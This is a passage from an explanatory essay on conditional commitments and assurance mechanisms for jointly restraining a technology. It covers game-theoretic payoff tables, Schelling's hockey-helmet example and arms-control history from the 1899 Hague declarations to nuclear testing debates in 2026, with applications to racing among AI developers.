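# Conditional commitments and assurance mechanisms for restraining a technology together

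## Why rivals adopt what they would rather avoid, and what a conditional promise changes

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back from something if named rivals, or enough of them, hold back too. Governments have used such promises to limit weapons, companies to limit what they make, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to limit how fast they build. An assurance mechanism is any arrangement that gives each side enough confidence in the others to make and keep such a promise. Both are meant for rivals who would all rather avoid a technology but adopt it because each expects the others to.

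Thomas Schelling, an economist, introduced the problem with an example from ice hockey in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). After an opponent's stick left Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins with a brain injury, *Newsweek* looked into why players still didn't wear helmets. Some were vain, many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green's injury that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he did not, as Boston's television viewers knew. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

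So the players wanted the rule but would not follow it alone, partly because of how wearing a helmet looks to others. Schelling pointed out that a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

### "If we don't, others will"

People who help build something they wish nobody would build often defend themselves by saying that their own conduct makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) discusses this excuse in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of an essay, and gives the example of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he refuses.

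The argument for adopting rests on two premises, that abstaining changes nothing and that it leaves the abstainer worse off. Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, find both in the case of carbon emissions, where a concerted effort would do a great deal of good but one person's effort alone does no good and leaves that person worse off.

The debate about AI focuses mostly on the premise that a country that holds back alone will fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.) *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think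 tank, that a lone American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the premise as a formula. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a positive coefficient ψ, so a country that pauses alone loses security if its rival races on. The formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both countries, so this loss follows from how it defines security.

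Abstaining may change more than it seems to, because rivals watch each other. Course notes on Glover's essay, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), discuss a political party that always loses. A vote for it elects nobody but may help prevent a spiral in which other supporters give up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply the same idea to states in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing convinces a country's opponents that they must race, while refraining makes them less likely to do so.

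Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants, matched in pairs, choose between Safe and Unsafe development over repeated rounds. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that individual risk preferences would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Instead, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These results come from exploratory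 analysis, so they are only suggestive. They indicate that rivals do respond to restraint, but winners had generally chosen Unsafe more often than losers, so restraint put players at a disadvantage in this game.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two small tables show how much depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to hold back or to adopt a technology. Joint restraint is worth 3 to each of them and joint adoption 1. If only one adopts, the sole adopter gets 4 and the sole abstainer 0. Either side then faces these payoffs:

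| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Adopt | 4 | 1 |

Adopting brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival adopts. Each side therefore does better by adopting, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even someone who is certain that the rival will hold back gets 1 more by adopting.

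Now suppose the sole adopter gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the technology also endangers its owner or because a lead is worth less than it seemed.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Adopt | 2 | 1 |

Each side now prefers to match the other's choice. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each side's better choice depends on the probability p that its rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and adopting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as adopting when 3p is at least 1 + p, or when p is at least 1/2.

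The payoff from being left behind may be far worse than 0. If the sole abstainer's payoff falls to −4 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is worth 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, which matches the 1 + p from adopting only when p reaches 5/6. In general, the required chance that the rival holds back is a/(a + b), where a is what a side loses by holding back when its rival adopts, and b is what it gains by holding back when its rival does the same. Both are 1 in the assurance table, and lowering the payoff to −4 raises a to 5.

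Fear of being left behind raises the confidence a side needs that its rival will hold back before it does the same, but it does not make that side want to adopt the technology if its rival holds back. Joint restraint remains the best outcome for both, and it is stable once each expects it of the other. The same holds in the model behind *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where making the loser's fate worse never turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The belief that falling behind would be a catastrophe is therefore a reason to demand very good evidence about the rival, not a reason to refuse an agreement.

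The required confidence also falls if waiting becomes safer. If the sole abstainer's payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, a one-in-three chance that the rival will abstain is enough. Schelling made this point about nuclear weapons in 1960, in a passage that Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* reproduces. If two duellists are both sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither gains by firing first, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will.

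Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits the race to build advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute a prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for the sole racer, 0 for the sole abstainer and 2 for joint racing. They then lower the sole racer's payoff to 3, since winning may not bring lasting dominance, and joint racing to 1. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. This is only narrowly true, because racing in their revised table still does at least as well as waiting whatever the rival does, and waiting matches it only if the rival is certain to wait. Katzke and Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the dangers of superintelligence make joint restraint better than racing alone, which makes the race an assurance game.

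In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue that two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared risk that acceleration creates, and in an assurance game if the gain is smaller than the risk. In every version of their model, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. Rivals can also have different preferences. Roussel and colleagues describe cases in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race because it sees a chance to overtake.

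In 1973, Schelling distinguished situations by what people need to reach the better outcome. In some, that outcome is self-enforcing once everyone confidently expects it, but people can stay stuck at the worse one because each is waiting for the others to switch. Communication may be enough to get them to switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, communication isn't enough, and he wrote that people need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's.

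### What a binding conditional promise does

In this version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the sole adopter still gets a payoff of 4, but before choosing, each side may sign a binding promise that the other can observe: "I hold back if you sign too." If either side refuses to sign, neither is bound to hold back, and both adopt.

| Payoff from signing or refusing | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
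|---|---|---|
| Sign | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |

If the rival signs, a side that also signs gets joint restraint and a payoff of 3, while a side that refuses releases the rival from its promise and leaves both with 1. If the rival refuses, both adopt and each gets 1, whether or not the other side signs. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever the rival signs.

The 4 for adopting alone and the 0 for abstaining alone no longer appear in the table, because neither side can adopt while the other abstains. The signing table would be the same even if the sole abstainer's payoff were −4. In terms of the "others will" argument, a promise to abstain now changes something, because the rival's restraint depends on it, and the side that makes it loses nothing if the rival doesn't sign.

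An unconditional promise achieves none of this, because a rival who believes it can still take the 4. In an example from *Words are not Wind* (2023), prisoner A announces that they will cooperate, and prisoner B, though fully convinced, does best by defecting. The paper's example of a promise that works is a wedding, where the couple are married only if both say yes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the general result that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma. It also notes that several one-sided conditional promises can amount to a single joint one.

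The idea of a conditional commitment is older than its formal treatment. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Schelling wrote in 1956 about a bargainer who commits himself to a conditional choice, and Nigel Howard studied conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma in 1971. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that computer programs able to read each other's code could cooperate in the same game.

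The wording of the condition matters. Two promises of the form "I hold back if you hold back" are both kept even if both sides adopt, since neither condition is met. A condition that refers to the other side's promise can also become circular. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the space of such commitments as recursive and potentially infinite. Making the condition a signature avoids this, because signing is a visible act and both conditions are met once both sides have signed. However, each side must then disclose its commitment, which the same paper describes as impractical in some settings.

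Although signing never makes a side worse off, neither side gains by signing if each expects the other to refuse, so the agreement may never start. Suppose legal fees or political trouble reduce the payoff from signing by 0.1. Signing is then worthwhile only if the rival is at least 5 percent likely to sign, a much lower threshold than 5/6.

### Where the result can fail

The result rests on three assumptions, and each has its own way of breaking down.

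In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise needs a penalty to make it binding, because a signer gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking its word. If a breach is discovered with probability d and the penalty is F, the promise holds only if d times F is at least 1, so a 50% chance of discovery requires a penalty of at least 2. In the assurance game, a signer that breaks its word gets 2 instead of 3, so the parties need no penalty, only confidence in each other. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the usual obstacles to arranging penalties: contracts leave cases out and are costly to enforce, and reputation works only where monitoring is accurate and the players are patient.

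The other side must see a breach in time to respond. Critics of AI agreements doubt this condition most. Aschenbrenner thinks breaking out of an agreement would be too easy near superintelligence. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the same 2026 post, argues that a country that finds out late cannot retaliate by building its own system, the way it could fire back in a nuclear war. If they are right, the 0 or the −4 returns to the table, and so does the need for high confidence. Their objection is more about inspection and timing than about the logic of the promise.

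Everyone whose restraint is needed must be able to sign. With two rivals, that means both. For larger groups, Schelling defined a number, k, as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraint even if everyone else carries on. For a lighthouse, k is the number of shipowners needed to make each one's share of the cost worth paying, and it may not matter how many others use the light for free. For whaling, the number who stay outside matters, because enough unrestrained whalers can ruin any amount of restraint by the rest. In another of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 100 owners have one vessel each, 90 of them can solve the problem by sailing only a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels on the water alongside the other 10. With 120 owners, all of them would have to take part.

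### The tools, and what each must settle

Tools for restraint differ mainly in what they ask of rivals.

| Tool | The promise | If a rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | To hold back without waiting for any rival | The promise stands |
| If-then commitment | To take a safety measure, or stop, if a stated danger appears | The promise stands |
| Conditional commitment | To hold back if named rivals, or enough of them, hold back too | The promise lapses if that rival was needed |
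| Assurance contract | To hold back once a set number have signed | It binds only if enough others sign |
| Dominant assurance contract | The same, with a payment to signers if too few others sign | Signers hold back or collect the payment |

In the signing table, a lone signer gets a payoff of 1, the same as a refuser. The payment in a dominant assurance contract breaks this tie in favor of signing.

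Whichever tool they choose, the parties must decide who has to join. In AI, the obvious candidates are the frontier developers, the companies building models at or near the highest existing capability. An agreement's threshold is the number or share of participants needed before it takes effect. A holdout is a rival who stays outside the agreement and can gain from the others' restraint or block it.

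The parties making a conditional promise also have to specify what triggers it and what it then requires. The trigger may be a signature, a date, a rival's conduct or a warning sign in a test. The promise may require a complete halt to development or pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

Each side also needs a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. A referee can see from across the rink whether a hockey player is wearing a helmet. Schelling contrasted such visible choices with carrying concealed weapons, where people cannot tell how many others are armed. He suggested that reliable checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons. AI development is closer to the concealed weapon, since most of it happens inside companies. One proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like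 access to an AI company.

An agreement also needs a consequence for breach, such as a fine, exposure, or the release of everyone else from their promises. Release is the easiest to impose, but in a prisoner's dilemma it deters only a rival who expects the others to notice the breach soon.

Finally, the parties must agree on what ends the restraint. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. But it does not specify who would judge when that consensus exists, so rivals who disagree could each resume development believing they had kept their word.

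## 1899 to 1991: arms limits that held only while rivals matched them

Governments wrote exit conditions into their arms agreements long before anyone had a theory of them. Delegates to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference adopted declarations against expanding bullets, poison gas shells and, for five years, bombing from balloons. According to *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*, 27 countries signed the gas declaration. Under the official text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the declaration applies only in a war between parties to it and "shall cease to be binding" once an outsider joins either side.

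The clause protects a party from having to face gas that it has promised not to use. Suppose two parties are at war, and an outsider that has made no such promise joins one of them with gas shells. Without the clause, the other party could not respond with gas without breaking its promise. The protection is crude, however, because any outsider that joins the war, even one with no gas, releases every belligerent from its promise to every other.

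The United States never joined the gas declaration. Britain stayed out for eight years, until the diplomatic note of 30 August 1907 in the FCDO's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907).

### Gas in the two world wars

The gas declaration collapsed in the First World War even though all the main belligerents of 1915 had already joined it, so the outsider clause was not the cause. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders near Ypres, and Germany argued that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain used its own gas cylinders at Loos five months later, and both sides went on to fire huge numbers of gas shells. Under the clause, the declaration formally lapsed for the whole war when the United States entered in April 1917, but by then nobody was keeping it. By common estimates, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties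 in the war, including some 90,000 deaths.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned the use of gas, this time by any means of delivery, and added bacteriological weapons. Its parties agree "to be bound as between themselves", a phrase that *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) examines. Many of them narrowed the promise further when they ratified. France declared in 1926 that it owed restraint only to other parties, and not to an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. The Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930 made the same two reservations, according to the reference site ProCon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, concludes that these reservations turned the Protocol into an agreement not to use such weapons first. It adds that the Protocol has no means of verification and leaves states free to make and stockpile the weapons.

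The French formula improved on the clause of 1899. A party could now disregard the ban if an enemy or that enemy's allies broke it, but only towards that enemy. An outsider that joined a war without using gas no longer freed the original parties to gas each other.

In the Second World War the major powers built up large stocks of gas but, apart from isolated incidents, did not use it on the battlefield against anyone who could retaliate in kind. They also made threats that matched the reservations to the Protocol. Churchill warned Germany in May 1942 that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States, which had still not ratified the Protocol, would never use gas first but would retaliate in full. The American freighter *John Harvey*, which German aircraft sank at Bari in December 1943, was carrying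 2,000 mustard gas bombs to retaliate with if Germany used gas first.

Restraint failed where the victims could not retaliate. Italy had ratified the Protocol but sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China for years and almost never against American forces. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its camps but kept thousands of tons of nerve agent away from the front. The United States refrained from using gas even though it was not a party to the Protocol. The use of gas was therefore linked much more closely to whether the victim could retaliate than to whether the user had joined the Protocol.

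Fear of retaliation also explains much of the difference from 1915. Germany then had by far the strongest chemical industry in Europe, and its commanders did not expect their enemies to retaliate quickly. By 1939 every major power assumed that its enemies had gas ready. An attack would be obvious within minutes, so the first user could count on only a brief advantage before retaliation left both sides worse off.

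The promise therefore had a smaller role, though probably a real one. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that decades of condemnation had made gas an illegitimate weapon, which kept armies from treating it as an ordinary one. Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that armies held back because they disliked gas and had not made it part of how they fought. Schelling stressed that "no gas" is a simple rule that enemies can observe without talking to each other, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much and where. When Churchill asked his chiefs of staff in July 1944 to consider using gas against Germany, he told them to set morality aside. They advised against it, largely because retaliation would follow and the military gain was doubtful, so the Protocol had little influence on that decision.

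### Battleships by ratio

Warships were easier to limit than gas because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished and unfinished. He then listed the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The five-power treaty of February 1922 fixed total tonnages for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

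| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The parties also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few named exceptions, and limited any later ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted because he thought Japan would lose an unrestricted building race with the United States.

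The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could have. All five navies soon began building cruisers at or near the maximum size, and some cheated. Italy's Zara class, for example, was more than 1,000 tons over the limit. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for cruiser numbers because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

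Britain, the United States and Japan set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the London treaty of 1930, and extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy refused to accept the new totals, which left two substantial navies free to build. Article 21, the "escalator" clause, addressed this risk by letting a party build extra tonnage if an outsider's building threatened its security. The party first had to tell the others how much it needed and why, and they could then add tonnage in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

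An outsider's conduct could therefore raise the limit without ending it, which was a considerable improvement on 1899. The second London treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936, used the same idea. It lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if the other Washington powers accepted that limit by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit returned to 16 inches, and the United States changed the guns on its new North Carolina class. Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its next battleships and kept them, because a redesign would have delayed ships it needed urgently. A party that keeps to a conditional limit before the condition is met can lose time or strength that it does not get back.

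By then Japan had left the system. Many of its naval officers found the ratios humiliating, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi in November 1930, months after his government accepted the London terms. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required. It demanded equal tonnage at the next conference and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. In 1938, after Japan declined to say what it was building, the three remaining powers invoked their escalator clause and raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had laid down the *Yamato* the previous November, at about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, behind screens that hid the hull, and Western navies underestimated the ship for years.

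The naval treaties stopped most battleship building for about 14 years, a long time for agreements without inspectors. Their clauses handled outsiders well, and an open notice of withdrawal gave everyone two years to prepare. But they could not hold a party that had come to prefer an open race to restraint on the terms available, and was therefore in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. The officers who controlled Japan's naval policy had reached that position by 1934.

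### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first halt to nuclear testing had even weaker backing than the naval treaties, because the three nuclear powers never signed an agreement. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but kept the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both did, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. In August President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for one year if the Soviet Union also stopped, starting on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. He would renew the suspension each year if the parties made progress towards an inspection system. Britain made a similar offer.

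The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its promise, but he kept to the suspension anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. At the end of 1959 he let the American commitment expire, saying only that the United States would give notice before it tested again. Soviet leaders had promised not to resume unless "the Western powers" did.

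France had made no promise, and it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. It conducted three more tests by April 1961. The Soviet government argued that France, as a NATO member, was gaining knowledge on behalf of the whole alliance. The Soviet condition had failed if France counted as one of "the Western powers", but no document specified whether it did.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest ever. The French tests look more like a justification for resuming than a cause. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, during the Berlin crisis, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it. By then, France had been testing for 17 months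 without provoking a Soviet test.

The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that his country should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium". Besides a moral reason, he gave the practical one that an open society could not keep its best scientists and laboratories on standby for years in case another country broke its promise, while a closed society could prepare in secret. The side that prepared would gain from the breach even if everyone detected the first explosion at once. In such a moratorium, a side that can detect a breach must therefore also be able to detect preparations for one, or stay ready to resume testing.

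American restraint had also been incomplete. During the moratorium, the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos ran a series of safety experiments that released tiny amounts of fission energy, but the government did not count these experiments as tests. What counts as a test is still disputed.

### Osgood's small first steps

While the moratorium was failing, the psychologist Charles Osgood was working out how rivals who did not trust each other could start to disarm without first agreeing on a treaty. He set out the method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and named it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. It runs as follows:

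1. One side announces a conciliatory step in advance, gives a date, and explains that the step belongs to a policy of reducing tension.
2. It invites the rival to respond but leaves the form of the response open.
3. It carries out the step on time, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and in a way that the rival can check.
4. It continues with modest steps for a while even without a reply, since a suspicious rival may at first take them for a trick.
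5. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival tries to exploit the situation, the first side resists just enough to restore the earlier position, and then tries again.

The initiator always keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional force to defend itself, so no single step can be fatal. It begins with unilateral restraint, and only the later, larger steps are conditional.

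Starting small lets a side move first with less confidence that its rival will follow. In the earlier version where joint restraint is worth 3, joint adoption 1 and abstaining alone −4, a side that gives up the whole technology first risks losing 5 to gain 2, so it needs a 5/7 chance that its rival will match it. If it gives up a tenth first, and a rival that matches this step will match the rest, it risks 0.5 for the same eventual gain and needs only a 1/5 chance. The calculation fails if the rival matches the minor steps but stops at the major ones, which is the natural worry about GRIT.

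In 1978 Svenn Lindskold reviewed experiments with laboratory games and found that announcing conciliatory moves and then carrying them out tended to bring more cooperation from the other player. But players in such games risk very little, and governments rarely deal with one issue at a time.

### Kennedy's offer and the 1963 test ban

In his 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the summer of 1963 as a real-world trial of the theory. On 10 June, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington urging Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and said it would "not be the first to resume."

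Etzioni traced a series of matching gestures. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union let a broadcast of it through without jamming. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, and the United States then dropped its objection to the full status of Hungary's delegation at the UN. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that he was halting production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications line. Talks on a test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July, and ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange was slowing before his assassination in November, partly because an election was approaching and allies such as West Germany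 were uneasy.

Etzioni read this as support for the psychological part of the theory. In his view, gestures that left the arsenals almost untouched had reduced tension, which made agreements possible. The sequence fits GRIT well, but it is weaker evidence that GRIT caused the result, because other explanations fit the same dates. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. Soviet talks with China collapsed that July, which gave Khrushchev a reason to seek calm with the West. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), placed the treaty within a wider settlement over Germany, including an understanding that West Germany would not get its own nuclear weapons.

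Kennedy's first step also required little sacrifice. Both countries had completed long series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and had not tested in the atmosphere since. The Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles than on bombers. Rivals can easily match each other when each offers something it can spare, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would match a painful step.

The negotiators applied what they had learned from 1961. Each side could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would require. Before the Senate approved the treaty, the American military chiefs asked for a vigorous underground programme and for readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, a readiness that Kennedy had found hard to maintain during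 an open-ended moratorium. Testing then moved into the permitted category, much as naval building had moved into cruisers, and both superpowers exploded more devices underground after 1963 than they had exploded in all environments before then.

France and China refused to sign the treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The superpowers complied anyway. In Schelling's terms, the two of them were the smallest group that gained from restraint even if others kept testing, because each cared mostly about the other's arsenal and neither French nor Chinese tests threatened to overturn the balance.

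### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. He feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads as it broke apart, and he wanted to give Mikhail Gorbachev a reason to withdraw them. Gorbachev replied eight days later.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
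|---|---|---|
| Land forces | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy the same types, and nuclear mines |
| Navy | Remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines |
| Strategic bombers | End their alert | End their alert |
| Other steps | Take some missiles off alert and cancel new ones | Move air-defence warheads to central stores and stop nuclear testing for a year |

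Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992, adding that Russia would destroy half of its air-defence warheads, half of its tactical air-launched weapons and a third of its sea-based tactical ones. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Much of this happened. The United States brought home its land-based short-range warheads, about 2,150 including those already stored there, and Bush reported in July 1992 that the naval withdrawal was complete. Russia had moved the Soviet tactical weapons out of Ukraine and the other republics by May 1992. It is harder to establish how many warheads were destroyed. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so outsiders could not tell how many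 should be destroyed or how many were.

The announcements gave no one the right to visit a depot or watch a warhead being dismantled. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not fully carried out its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that these had been goodwill measures, not obligations. Both sides could have been sincere, and no one had records that would settle the dispute.

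The withdrawals are still the strongest case for matched announcements. They covered thousands of weapons within months, and a treaty might have come too late. But each government also had its own reasons to remove these weapons, which were hard to guard and becoming less useful militarily, so again the rivals were matching steps that neither found very difficult.

### Nuclear testing in late 2026

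Gorbachev's one-year halt to testing turned into a longer one. The United States held its last explosive test in September 1992, and China and France stopped testing in 1996. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it cannot enter into force until certain named states ratify it. The big powers' restraint therefore still rests on voluntary moratoria. These have continued despite Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998 and six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, far more testing by outsiders than occurred during the moratorium of 1958.

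Suspicion among the largest powers has done more damage. On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests warheads. Some listeners thought he meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that other countries would follow a full American test and would have more to learn from testing than the United States.

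The phrase "on an equal basis" makes American restraint conditional on what others do, and the parties disagree about what others have done. US officials allege that China conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Russia and China deny that they have tested, according to Lederer (2026), *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, reviewed the evidence in an October speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026). He said that nobody has independently confirmed the American accusations and that the seismic data from 2020 are inconclusive. A very small explosion could escape the monitoring network or look like an earthquake, and no state can demand an inspection while the treaty is not in force.

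A conditional moratorium is fragile under these circumstances, because a false accusation can release a party as easily as a true one, but it has held so far. In an earlier September speech with the same title, Kimball said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps in 2026 to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring its options. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, but its foreign ministry said on 24 September 2026 that it still observes its moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. In the same statement, the ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to that restraint.

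Some current efforts are meant to supply the missing evidence. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a large cavity muffles the shock, to get better at detecting real ones. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor each other's subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. By October 2026 the United States was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

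Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement set out no steps towards limits. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese were willing to stop but had asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons in return, which he called "a hard thing".

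## 1972 to 2026: arms treaties with and without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Like the withdrawals of 1991, it gave no country the right to inspect another. A party that suspects a breach can raise it with the suspected country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

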